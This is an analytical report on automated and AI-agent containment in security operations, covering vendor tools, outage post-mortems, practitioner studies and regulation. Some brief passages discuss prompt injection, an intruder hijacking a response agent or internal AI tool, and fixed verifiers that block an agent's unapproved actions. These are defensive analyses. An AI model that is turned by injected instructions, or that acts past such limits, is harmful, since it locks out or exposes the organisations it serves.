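Microsoft's software combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. "Containing" a user temporarily blocks the account on protected machines but leaves it enabled in the company's directory, while "disabling" a user suspends the account itself. A newer action, still in preview, isolates a device from almost everything except the security services that staff need to investigate.

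Microsoft's system is closer to a set of trained detectors with prepared responses than to an agent that plans its own investigation. Microsoft lists decision trees, neural networks, models of the links between devices and accounts, and small language models among its components. The company tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

Microsoft defines its 99% confidence as detector precision, the share of detections that are real attacks. At that precision, isolating the retailer's order database would have an expected cost of $3,000, compared with $198,000 for waiting, so the software should act first even though isolating the database by mistake would cost $300,000.

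A team should be reluctant to rely on the figure in this way. Precision could be 99% across all customers but much lower on unusual servers, whose normal traffic may look like an attack. The figure also measures whether an attack was real, while the harm depends on whether the software contained the right machine. Microsoft grades its own detections, partly with machine-learning outputs and the same kind of correlation that triggers the response. If the detector and the grading both misclassify a harmless event as an attack, it counts as a success.

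Customers can easily misunderstand the approval settings. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists the level "Semi - require approval for all folders", under which all remediation actions require approval. But Microsoft's configuration guide states that the "Semi" level allows attack disruption to act without manual approval. An administrator who chooses the strictest "Semi" setting may therefore expect to approve containment actions that will run without approval. To exempt a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to select "No automated response", which also switches off automatic investigation for that group.

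Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection, and a customer who wants to opt out entirely must open a support case. By default, the software also covers critical machines. When an attacker compromises one, the software blocks that machine's address with more specific mechanisms intended to stop the attack without interrupting work. This resembles the narrower interim action that a protected-asset list needs, though a company would have to test whether its order database keeps running.

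Staff can reverse an action by selecting the device or account and releasing it. Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, because an early release could let the attacker resume the attack. Isolation in the preview feature ends after a limited time, even though this could reconnect an infected machine.

Other automation can undo containment by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that all active employees have enabled accounts. It could re-enable a stolen account in the middle of an attack, even with both programs working as designed. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that, under certain conditions, an attacker could also use the automated response to disable all user accounts.

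### Sophos's managed service

Sophos reports that over 12 months its systems took 89 seconds from the creation of a case to a fully automated response, and that AI closed 52% of cases without human intervention. These figures come from a large service in production, so they are more informative than a demonstration, but Sophos does not publish the data behind them.

The 89-second figure covers only cases that AI is authorised to resolve, so it excludes the slower and harder ones. Timing starts when the software creates a case, which may be long after the intruder arrived. Sophos does not specify whether the figure is a mean or a median. Still, if detection is prompt, a response that fast would be faster than most breakout times that security companies report.

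The 52% is harder to interpret because it combines cases dismissed as harmless with contained attacks. Suppose AI closes 520 of every 1,000 cases. If it dismisses 500 as harmless and contains an attack in the other 20, the main risk for a buyer is missed intrusions. If it contains something in 200 of the 520, wrongful isolation becomes a much bigger concern.

Sophos's own descriptions also differ on how much the software does alone. In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor describes two agents. One removes duplicates, recognises authorised security tests and assigns a severity. The other plans an investigation, runs searches, revises the plan and produces a verdict with recommended actions. Analysts then "confirm findings, refine conclusions, and take action". Some of the 52% may be routine, low-severity events that Hovor says the service handles automatically, but that would not explain who or what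 carries out the automated responses in the 89-second figure.

Sophos lists the response actions its service supports but doesn't separate those taken by analysts from those taken by software. Most of the actions have an obvious reversal. For example, an isolated machine can be reconnected, and a blocked address can be unblocked. The list includes no reversal for deleting a file or terminating a process.

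Sophos' *MDR threat response* sets out three modes that let customers choose how much authority to give the company. In "Authorize", Sophos contains threats first and informs the customer afterwards. In "Collaborate", it needs written permission before it acts. In "Notify Only", it takes no action. Customers who choose "Collaborate" can opt to let Sophos act without permission if it has telephoned every contact and nobody has acknowledged the call, which is a sensible way to handle overnight incidents.

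The guide to these modes refers to Sophos' operations team and does not mention AI. The service contract, Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, defines a response action as one that Sophos performs manually or through automated systems. A customer who selects "Authorize" should therefore assume that software may act alone. Sophos' *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* acknowledges that AI cannot yet manage breach notifications or talks with those affected, so people still handle communication with outsiders.

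Montenegro (2026), in *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, praises Sophos for publishing production figures at all, but calls the rate of false positives among its containment actions "the real test". Montenegro works for Futurum, a research firm that does business with many technology companies, so this reservation does not come from a hostile critic.

### Blackpoint's identity agent

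Blackpoint Cyber released its agent in July 2026. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. The agent then acts if its confidence passes a threshold for a known attack pattern, such as a suspicious login or a new mailbox rule that could hide an intruder's messages. It suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends active sessions and logs its reasoning. Anything below the threshold goes to an analyst with the agent's reasoning.

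The agent appears to take the same set of actions each time it responds. If so, the learned part decides whether to act and on which account, and the rest works much like a playbook. Such an agent is easier to test than one that devises a new response for each case.

Blackpoint Cyber says it contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. It does not publish the threshold or the error rate. Before release, the agent ran alongside analysts until its recommendations "consistently matched" their judgement, but the company gives no rate of agreement. Agreement is also an imperfect test, because a model that learns from analysts' decisions can learn their mistakes. The agent continues to retrain on those decisions, so a customer who tested it in July may have a different model by December.

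Blackpoint Cyber's two announcements, both dated 8 July, also give different figures for the training data: nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in the press release, but millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in the longer post. The discrepancy is little indication of how well the agent works, but it is a reason to ask for the underlying numbers.

Neither announcement explains how a customer reverses a mistake. Re-enabling an account does not restore its old password. This is a nuisance for an employee, but a program that signs in with the account won't work again until someone updates every copy of the old password. Neither announcement mentions a list of accounts that the agent must leave alone.

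### The missing figures

None of the three companies publishes how many machines and accounts its software wrongly contained, or how long people waited for release. Microsoft's precision figure comes closest, but the company does not give the number of actions or a breakdown by type of target, so outsiders cannot use the figure to estimate the expected harm from wrong containments.

Both numbers matter at Blackpoint's volume. The company says that in 2025 it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average, or about 29,000 that year. If an agent acted that often and was wrong 1% of the time, it would lock out about 290 people by mistake. At $50 an hour, the mistakes would cost about $3,700 if everyone got back in within 15 minutes, and about $117,000 if everyone lost an eight-hour day.

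Individual customers would struggle to measure the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of actions are wrong, a SOC would need about 300 actions in a row without a mistake, which many organisations will not reach in several years. Vendors have enough cases, and could report wrong actions and release times separately for laptops, servers, employee accounts and service accounts.

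Customers can still collect part of the evidence. Microsoft provides a searchable table of every automatic action across an organisation, with a status showing whether each one still applies. But an account that staff released because the software was wrong has the same "inactive" status as one they released after removing a real intruder. The SOC therefore has to record the reason for each release at the time, along with when the action began and when somebody first complained. Even then, the count of mistaken actions will be too low, because some expire or go unnoticed.

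The cases that software closes need a separate check, since no one complains about a missed attack. As with cleared emails, Sophos could have analysts recheck a random sample of the 52%, and it could publish how many were real attacks. If it did the same for some of the analysts' own cases, buyers could tell whether the software makes more mistakes than the analysts do.

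## Security responses that caused outages or lockouts

Vendors seldom publish how often their software blocks or isolates the wrong target, but an outage that thousands of customers notice is hard to hide, and some operators later publish a minute-by-minute account of what went wrong. In the five main cases here, a step meant to stop or prevent abuse caused the damage. None of the operators reports that an AI agent chose the harmful action, and public accounts of an agent doing so are hard to find.

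### A phishing complaint that shut down a storage service

On 6 February 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was handling a complaint about a phishing site stored on R2, its file storage service. An operator should have disabled only the storage area or address in the complaint, but instead disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every request to R2 (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare incident on February 6, 2025*). All R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, and Cloudflare's video and image services failed with them. Customers lost no stored files, but log deliveries to R2 lost up to 13.6% of their data, which some security teams might have needed as evidence. Cloudflare does not say how many customers were affected.

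The operator's tool did not recognise that the gateway belonged to one of Cloudflare's own accounts. Cloudflare already had checks that prevented staff from accidentally blocking its internal hostnames, but they did not cover the more damaging action of disabling a product.

Critical alerts that R2 was down began five minutes after the mistake, but they didn't show the cause. Engineers took another 25 minutes to find in the service's records that the gateway had been disabled. They tried to switch it back on with an internal tool, but the tool depended on R2, so another team with deeper access had to restore the gateway. A SOC could get stuck in the same way if it isolated the server that runs its SOAR platform, because the playbook for reconnecting it would be on that server.

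A fixed rule would almost certainly have prevented this outage, and Cloudflare has since added one that blocks operators from disabling products in internal accounts. A script that could disable only the storage area named in the complaint would also have prevented it. The company is starting to require a second person to approve unusual disabling actions, but that person would see the same valid phishing complaint and might not recognise the account either. An agent with the operator's permissions could have made the same mistake.

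### A suspended account and an eight-hour recovery

Railway hosts software for more than three million users and ran part of its own infrastructure on Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's main account. Railway's *Incident Report* on the outage (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as part of an automated action against many accounts. According to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), Google had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining.

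InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has not publicly explained the decision, so nobody outside Google knows whether a script or a trained model selected the accounts. Railway says Google did not contact customers before the suspension, but TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users about suspicious activity.

Railway's engineers identified the automated suspension nine minutes after their first alert and regained access to the account ten minutes later. Restoring full service took almost eight more hours because disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery, and Railway then restarted its services gradually to avoid overloading them. A burst of retried requests also led GitHub, which many Railway users rely on to log in, to limit Railway's connections automatically, which prolonged the disruption. Programs that Railway hosted outside Google Cloud kept running, but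 users could not reach them once stored routing information expired, because the system that supplied new routes was inside the suspended account.

(Railway gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, although its timeline shows failures at 22:10 and a diagnosis at 22:19. The suspension must have started earlier than the stated time.)

An estimate of C based on how quickly Google could lift a suspension would have been far too low. For the retailer's order database, an 18-minute outage gave a threshold of 13% for acting first. An eight-hour outage raises C to $800,000 and the threshold to 80%. A team that rehearses a reversal should therefore time the rehearsal until users can work again, because restoring access may be only the first step.

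Outsiders don't know how Google selected the accounts, so they cannot tell whether a better script or a learned agent would have spared Railway. A fixed rule that sent suspensions of very large customers to a person for review would have given someone a chance to catch the error. Railway should have been easy to identify as a very large customer, because it spends an eight-figure sum with Google Cloud every year, according to a report cited by TechRadar. During the review, Google could have stopped only the machines that looked suspicious.

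### A precaution that looked like a theft

Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage their employees' sign-ins. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person signed in without another password check, instead of only information about the tokens. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) quotes a notice in which Microsoft says that this affected a small percentage of users and that it corrected the logging at once.

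Microsoft invalidated tokens that may have leaked, as a precaution. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, Microsoft admitted that it had "inadvertently" generated alerts about compromised credentials. Users at many organisations were locked out. One user received an error code for conditional access, the feature with which an organisation sets its own sign-in rules, so at least some lockouts probably came from customers' rules reacting to a false alert. It makes sense to cancel a token that may have leaked, and to lock an account whose credentials someone has stolen, but the trouble came from letting the first response trigger the second.

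*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), written by an affected administrator, describes a lockout on Saturday 19 April. The writer and other administrators suspected a new Microsoft application, MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in the organisation's directory at 05:00 that day. Microsoft dates the false alerts to a five-hour period on 20 April, and the published accounts do not explain the difference in dates.

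They also leave out how many accounts Microsoft's alerts locked and how long users waited. The administrator found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health dashboard. Without a notice there, an organisation had to treat each alert as a possible theft, which makes reversal slow even if unlocking an account takes seconds.

A person at an approval gate might not have helped much, because it was Easter weekend and the reviewer would have seen a warning from Microsoft itself that the user's credentials had leaked. A rate limit on lockouts would have been more useful, because most employees could have kept working. An agent could have looked for suspicious sign-ins and found none, though a thief may hold a stolen token for days before using it. Microsoft could also have invalidated a few tokens first and checked which alerts appeared.

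Changing a program's credentials can do more damage than locking a person's account. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine replacement of the credentials that the R2 Gateway uses to reach stored files. Engineers deployed the new credentials incorrectly, and for 67 minutes all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. The outage lasted longer than necessary because the engineers could not easily see which credentials the gateway was using.

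This was maintenance, but a SOC that resets a stolen service password runs the same risk with less time to prepare. In routine work, engineers can confirm that every program uses the new password before they disable the old one. During an attack, the intruder can keep using the old password while engineers check. A list prepared in advance of the programs that use each credential would shorten the delay.

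### An emergency firewall change

In December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory to check it for attacks. According to *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers began gradually raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off.

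The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so turning it off must have looked like a low-regret action. But the engineers used a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. The change made the servers skip a rule that started a second set of rules, and Cloudflare had never used its emergency switch on a rule of that type. Servers running an older version of its software skipped the rule correctly, but then looked for the results it would have produced and, finding none, returned an error to the visitor.

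The failure affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Once engineers reverted the change, the same system that had spread the mistake within seconds spread the correction within about a minute.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the emergency switch, so a script running it would have caused the same outage. A second approver would probably have agreed to turn off an unused tool. An agent reviewing the code might have found the years-old bug, but only if someone had thought the change needed a review.

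A staged rollout would have limited the damage even if nobody had predicted the failure. If the change had gone first to 1% of servers carrying a typical mix of traffic, about 0.28% of requests would have failed instead of 28%. Cloudflare already knew it needed this control. On 18 November, another security-related change had spread through its whole network and caused a longer outage. The company had not finished building the safeguards when the second outage came 17 days later.

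### Rules that outlasted the emergency

GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes a much smaller error. GitHub had added blocking rules during past waves of abuse and left them in place. The rules blocked requests that combined technical patterns once found in abusive traffic with other signs of misuse. Later, some ordinary visitors matched both and received a message that they had made too many requests, even if they had only followed a link.

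In the hour before the cleanup, GitHub wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would wrongly block 3,000 to 4,000 of them, which would barely show on a graph of its total errors. GitHub found the problem only because users complained on social media. To find the rules responsible, staff had to trace the blocked requests through several layers of systems, each with its own log format. GitHub does not report how many people it blocked or how long the rules had been blocking legitimate requests.

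The rules may have been the right decision at the time, but they should have had an expiry date, or at least a scheduled review. GitHub now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary unless somebody documents a decision to keep them. An agent with only read access could help by regularly comparing what each rule blocks with its original purpose.

### Finding the cause and undoing it

Three of the operators' timelines are detailed enough to separate the time spent finding the cause from the time spent recovering.

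| Harmful action | Who or what acted | Time to find the cause | Time from there to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the R2 Gateway | An operator | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Suspending Railway's account | Google's automated system | 9 minutes after the first alert | Almost 8 hours |
| Turning off the firewall testing tool | Engineers following a standard procedure | Under 24 minutes | The rest of the 25-minute outage |

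A log of response actions that on-call engineers can search by time would probably have shortened the R2 outage. The disablement took effect only a minute or two before the failures began, so it should have stood out as a likely cause. Whenever a service fails, an agent could automatically compare the start of the failure with the times of recent response actions. It could not have made the broken undo tool work, or rebuilt Railway's network any faster than Google's systems allowed.

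Fixed constraints look like the best remedy in most of these cases partly because of hindsight. After an outage, it is easy to name the rule that would have stopped it, but beforehand a team has to choose among hundreds of possible rules, any of which can also block a response it needs. Another reason is that operators prefer to announce fixes they can build. Limits on the size and duration of an action depend less on hindsight, because they reduce the damage from mistakes nobody foresaw.

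We cannot tell from these cases whether people or software make mistakes at a higher rate. If scripts took a million actions a month and caused one outage, while people took 1,000 and also caused one, the public would read two post-mortems, even though each human action was 1,000 times as likely to cause an outage. Successful responses also go unpublished. If Google's action stopped real abuse on hundreds of other accounts, a fair assessment would have to include them, but only Google could count them.

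Small errors are even less likely to become public. An employee whose laptop is disconnected for an hour calls the help desk, and no one outside the company hears about it. GitHub's case is unusual because the company chose to write about an error that affected so few requests. The lack of cases involving agents is poor evidence that agents are safe, since few organisations let them contain attacks without approval. An operator may also describe an agent's decision only as "automated", the word Railway used for Google's decision.

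### Rushed patches and a hijacked AI tool

Two events of late 2026 raise different problems from these examples, though they may look similar. On 17 November, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of parts of the internal network on which its staff share classified information. Matishak (2026) reports three days of disruption in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after patches related to PHP, a common programming language.

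*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this and outages at banks to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. The evidence for the NSA's part is incomplete. The NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance", and *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on the pressure to patch many systems immediately, "often all at once". If that happened at the NSA, the case resembles Cloudflare's firewall outage, and a staged rollout might have helped. The case provides no evidence about how well an agent chooses a response, because nobody has reported that an agent chose to install the patches.

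The other event was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance blamed an engineer's compromised laptop. A few days later, the company said the attackers had also used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance's AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its currency.

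Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals as a protective measure, deliberately inconveniencing its legitimate customers. This was probably sensible. If the suspension cost $50 million and could have prevented another $3 billion in losses, even a 2% chance of preventing them would have justified it. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company also rebuilt systems and revoked credentials linked to the affected engineers.

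The AI tool is relevant because of what it could access, and no report describes it as choosing a response to the attack. A response agent may have more dangerous permissions than an ordinary office tool. An intruder who hijacked an agent that can disable accounts could start with the responders' accounts. A deterministic verifier that blocked attempts to disable responders' emergency accounts would still work if the agent had no permission to change it.

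## What practitioners and official guidance say

People who work in SOCs generally want language models to assist them, and few would let a model make decisions alone. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. All had used language models, and 19 were in the EU.

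In interviews averaging 79 minutes, participants suggested uses for a model, rated each for impact and feasibility, drew their ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. They thought models were useful for writing reports and summarising threat news, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The researchers also asked participants to rate five risks: over-reliance, hallucination (invented information), bias, data leaks and a gradual loss of accuracy. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may miss an attack. But the researchers' list left out prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that the model reads. Many participants raised it anyway. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants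 worry more about over-reliance or prompt injection.

Only a minority of practitioners would trust a model to decide alone. One analyst thought automated response was too risky. Another thought delay was riskier, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This is reasonable for an ordinary employee's account, since a lost eight-hour day at $50 an hour costs $400. Locking an account that runs payroll could cost far more, so the two analysts may have had different accounts in mind.

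A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed attack is very expensive, but real attacks are so rare that the time spent on false alarms adds up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks.

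Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack. A cautious setting raises the model's detection rate from 90% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless alerts it passes to analysts from 1% to 5%. Analysts then get about 400 more false alarms a day and catch one more attack every 11 days. At ten minutes per alert, catching each extra attack takes about 740 hours of analyst time, which costs $74,000 at $100 an hour. That may still be worthwhile, but it isn't obvious.

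The extra alerts could also worsen over-reliance, because participants named time pressure and fatigue among its causes. The preference only suits alerts that somebody will review, because a false alarm can disconnect a server if software acts on the model's verdict.

A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that when a tool works well, people skip a review, then skip another, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Participants had often only planned their other safeguards. Almost all mentioned retrieval, which gives a model relevant documents and records before it answers, but only one reported using it.

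### Autonomy by task

Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 experts from 23 organisations for *Navigating Autonomy* (2024). The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024, before most current agents existed. Most of the experts were chief information security officers, and they had 15 years of experience on average. The researchers described five levels of automation and asked the experts which level would suit each of their tasks.

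| Level | The person's part | Tasks the experts suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision support | Decides with the machine's help | Assessing risks, drafting policies |
| 2. Approval | Accepts or rejects each proposal | Isolating machines or patching in a major incident |
| 3. Veto | Can stop an action | Tasks with far-reaching or hard-to-reverse effects |
| 4. Execute and inform | Learns what the machine did | Configuring firewalls, testing defences |
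| 5. Full automation | None for the individual action | Continuous monitoring, assigning and checking user privileges |

The experts' reasons resemble the threshold rule. They would give a machine more freedom when a task was urgent, and less when its mistakes would be likely, severe or permanent. If an attack would be expensive and the response was reversible, they preferred to let the machine act and undo the action later.

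Some of their examples fit these reasons poorly. Changes to a firewall's configuration caused Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, so level 4 is risky for such changes unless they go to a few servers first. Fully automating changes to user privileges could lock staff out or give an intruder more access. The experts also had trouble applying the veto level, which is a weak safeguard for irreversible actions.

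*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a SOC starts using such tools. Two doctoral students spent six months with a multinational company's SOC, working remotely with 18 participants. They built tools that wrote search queries, found computers missing from the security system and drafted explanations of incidents.

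The first query tool disappointed analysts because it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the students added a field for the actual logs and examples from analysts' own work, but they still treated the model's output as provisional. They checked whether they could understand the output, whether similar inputs gave consistent answers and whether it saved more effort than it took to verify.

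Here the limit on autonomy came from the company more than from the analysts. The tool for finding missing computers needed to query internal systems by itself, but discussions with the company's AI governance team produced no approval, so analysts kept entering the data by hand. This tool only needed to look up records and draft emails, so a SOC that wants an agent to isolate machines would probably have a harder time getting approval.

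One new recruit said they began investigations with the incident tool to get an idea of how to proceed. This probably saves time, but the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study worried about such users, because people with little expertise are more likely to trust a model's suggestion. Some also thought that only experts could reliably spot the model's errors, which is a problem if beginners benefit most from using it.

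### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence of why people accept or refuse a tool, and of obstacles that a laboratory test would miss, such as the governance team's decision. People who admit to skipping checks are more credible than people who claim to check everything, because the admission makes them look worse. But interviews cannot establish how often a model errs or whether a reviewer would catch the error. Thurner and colleagues' participants mostly blamed bad answers on missing data about their organisations, but the researchers caution that security experts may misjudge why a model fails.

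The samples also make it hard to estimate how common an opinion is. Thurner and colleagues recruited people with an interest in language models, mostly in Western Europe, while Roch and colleagues spoke mainly to managers. Analysts elsewhere could be more or less cautious than these two studies suggest. Hahn and colleagues observed actual work, but only at one company and with tools they had built themselves. They did not test whether the tools made investigations more accurate.

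### The argument over speed

In *The Defender's Dilemma*, Aubley (2026) calls autonomous AI essential because traditional security struggles to keep pace with attackers, and in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) urges defenders to take AI "off the leash". Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, also warns that AI attacks can outrun human defences. The argument is that a playbook that waits for approval in effect does nothing if an intruder can reach the domain controller before anyone responds.

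Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the claim that the fastest attacks require AI defences. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that attacks were fast long before language models. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. He also argues that language models are among the slowest forms of automation.

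Hutchins is right that speed alone justifies acting without approval but not using an agent, since a playbook can isolate a machine in less time than a model takes to generate a paragraph. But unlike a worm, which repeats the same steps, the AI agent that attacked the Argentine healthcare organisation changed tactics in 29 seconds. A playbook for the first tactic might have missed the second. An agent could help to recognise the change, and a script could still isolate the machine.

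### Waiting for a person, or setting limits in advance

People who want certain decisions to wait for a person have two good arguments: a model can lack context, and it can be unclear who is accountable for its mistakes. A manager in Thurner and colleagues' study had a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that they were routine. A security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model's mistake let ransomware encrypt a customer's files.

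A decision that depends on context should go to someone who has that context, who may be the owner of the backup system instead of the analyst on duty. Accountability does not always require someone to approve each action, since a manager can take responsibility for a rule before software applies it. One analyst's SOC already works this way and releases a playbook only after at least two people have agreed to it. Advance approval is less useful for talks with customers, lawyers or the press. The experts Roch and colleagues consulted thought these talks needed empathy and political skill, and nobody can write a rule for every conversation.

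A third position would let agents choose actions within limits that people have set. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) defines four roles for agents, each with its own level of autonomy, and proposes a new SOC function to configure and supervise them. The main advantage of a fixed limit is that it still works when the agent is wrong and the reviewer is tired. For example, the verifier in SOCpilot blocked unapproved restorations regardless of the model's stated justification. But somebody has to foresee the dangerous cases, and a limit on actions doesn't help when the agent misclassifies an attack as harmless.

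Vendors on more than one side of this debate have a commercial interest in it. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) recommends "governed, agentic defense" and shows how to build it with Microsoft's own products. Stellar Cyber's *The Human-augmented autonomous SOC* says that people will always be essential to SOC decisions, but the company also sells a platform for automating SOC work. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but buyers should still ask both vendors for error rates, which general claims about speed or human judgement don't provide.

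### What official guidance advises

The main official text on SOAR is the non-binding guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with CISA and other agencies in 2025. Its version for executives, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), states that automated actions "do not replace human incident responders". That statement does not mean people must approve every action, since the version for practitioners gives quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses. The practitioner version also says that SOAR matches the speed of attackers who use automation.

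The agencies are more restrictive about which organisations should automate. They consider SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation that has no SIEM, has only just set one up, or lacks an experienced security team. They recommend getting log analysis right first. They also want security staff to choose what to automate, engineers to design it, developers to judge its effect on in-house software, and legal or risk experts to consider the consequences.

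*CISA's New SOAR Guidance Shows Where Automation Must Go Next*, from D3 Security, presents the guidance as confirming what security professionals have long experienced with SOAR. D3 Security sells SOC automation, and a reader could just as reasonably take the guidance as a reason to postpone buying it.

For organisations new to detecting attacks, the agencies suggest keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year, and logs that only provide context for 90 days. Ninety days could be too short for logs that an agent relies on, because espionage cases in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 122 days. An organisation might delete the logs before discovering that the agent had wrongly closed an alert. Saving the evidence with each verdict would avoid this.

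The agencies also recommend testing the SOAR platform regularly with well-known attack techniques, and occasionally with new ones, to check that it acts on alerts as intended. These tests would expose a playbook that has stopped working but might not expose one that isolates harmless machines, so a SOC should also include in them harmless events that look suspicious.

NIST's 2025 guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 revision 3, builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's examples of containment include security products acting automatically and responders choosing actions manually. Like the SOAR guidance, the NIST guide leaves organisations to decide which actions need approval. Neither document gives detailed rules for a language-model agent that chooses its own response.

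### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study disagreed about the law. One analyst in the EU believed there were no regulations, while an engineer, also in the EU, called regulations "showstoppers" for automation. Neither description fits the EU's AI Act of 2024 well.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, although it has a two-person rule for certain biometric identification systems.

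Most SOC tools probably fall outside this article. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55, an explanatory note that guides the act's interpretation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only isolates infected office computers would therefore not be high-risk just because a power company uses it.

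An agent that also controls physical equipment might count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A tool that scores employees' conduct to find insider threats might too, because the act's list of high-risk uses separately covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. The duties for listed uses were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Organisations with such tools need to check which date is in force. Other laws, such as those on data protection, can apply to a SOC whether or not its tools are high-risk.

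### Human approval and over-reliance

Practitioners fear that analysts will accept a model's wrong answers, yet the remedy they favour is to have analysts verify those answers, which relies on the same attention they doubt. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did accept many wrong verdicts that an email was safe, so the fear seems justified and the remedy seems incomplete.

Awareness of automation bias, as in Article 14, is unlikely to be enough. In the life-support simulator, seeing the aid fail seemed to protect students better than a warning did. This favours planted errors over the awareness training some practitioners recommend.

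A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers judge separately. If each would independently approve 40% of wrong actions, both would approve only 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and the same persuasive explanation, the figure could stay close to 40%. Showing the second reviewer the evidence without either verdict would preserve more of the benefit but take longer.

Requiring human approval makes most sense where the reviewer has information that the system lacks, or the authority to accept an outage. Roch and colleagues warn that if experts insist on approving everything, AI may not react in time during an attack.
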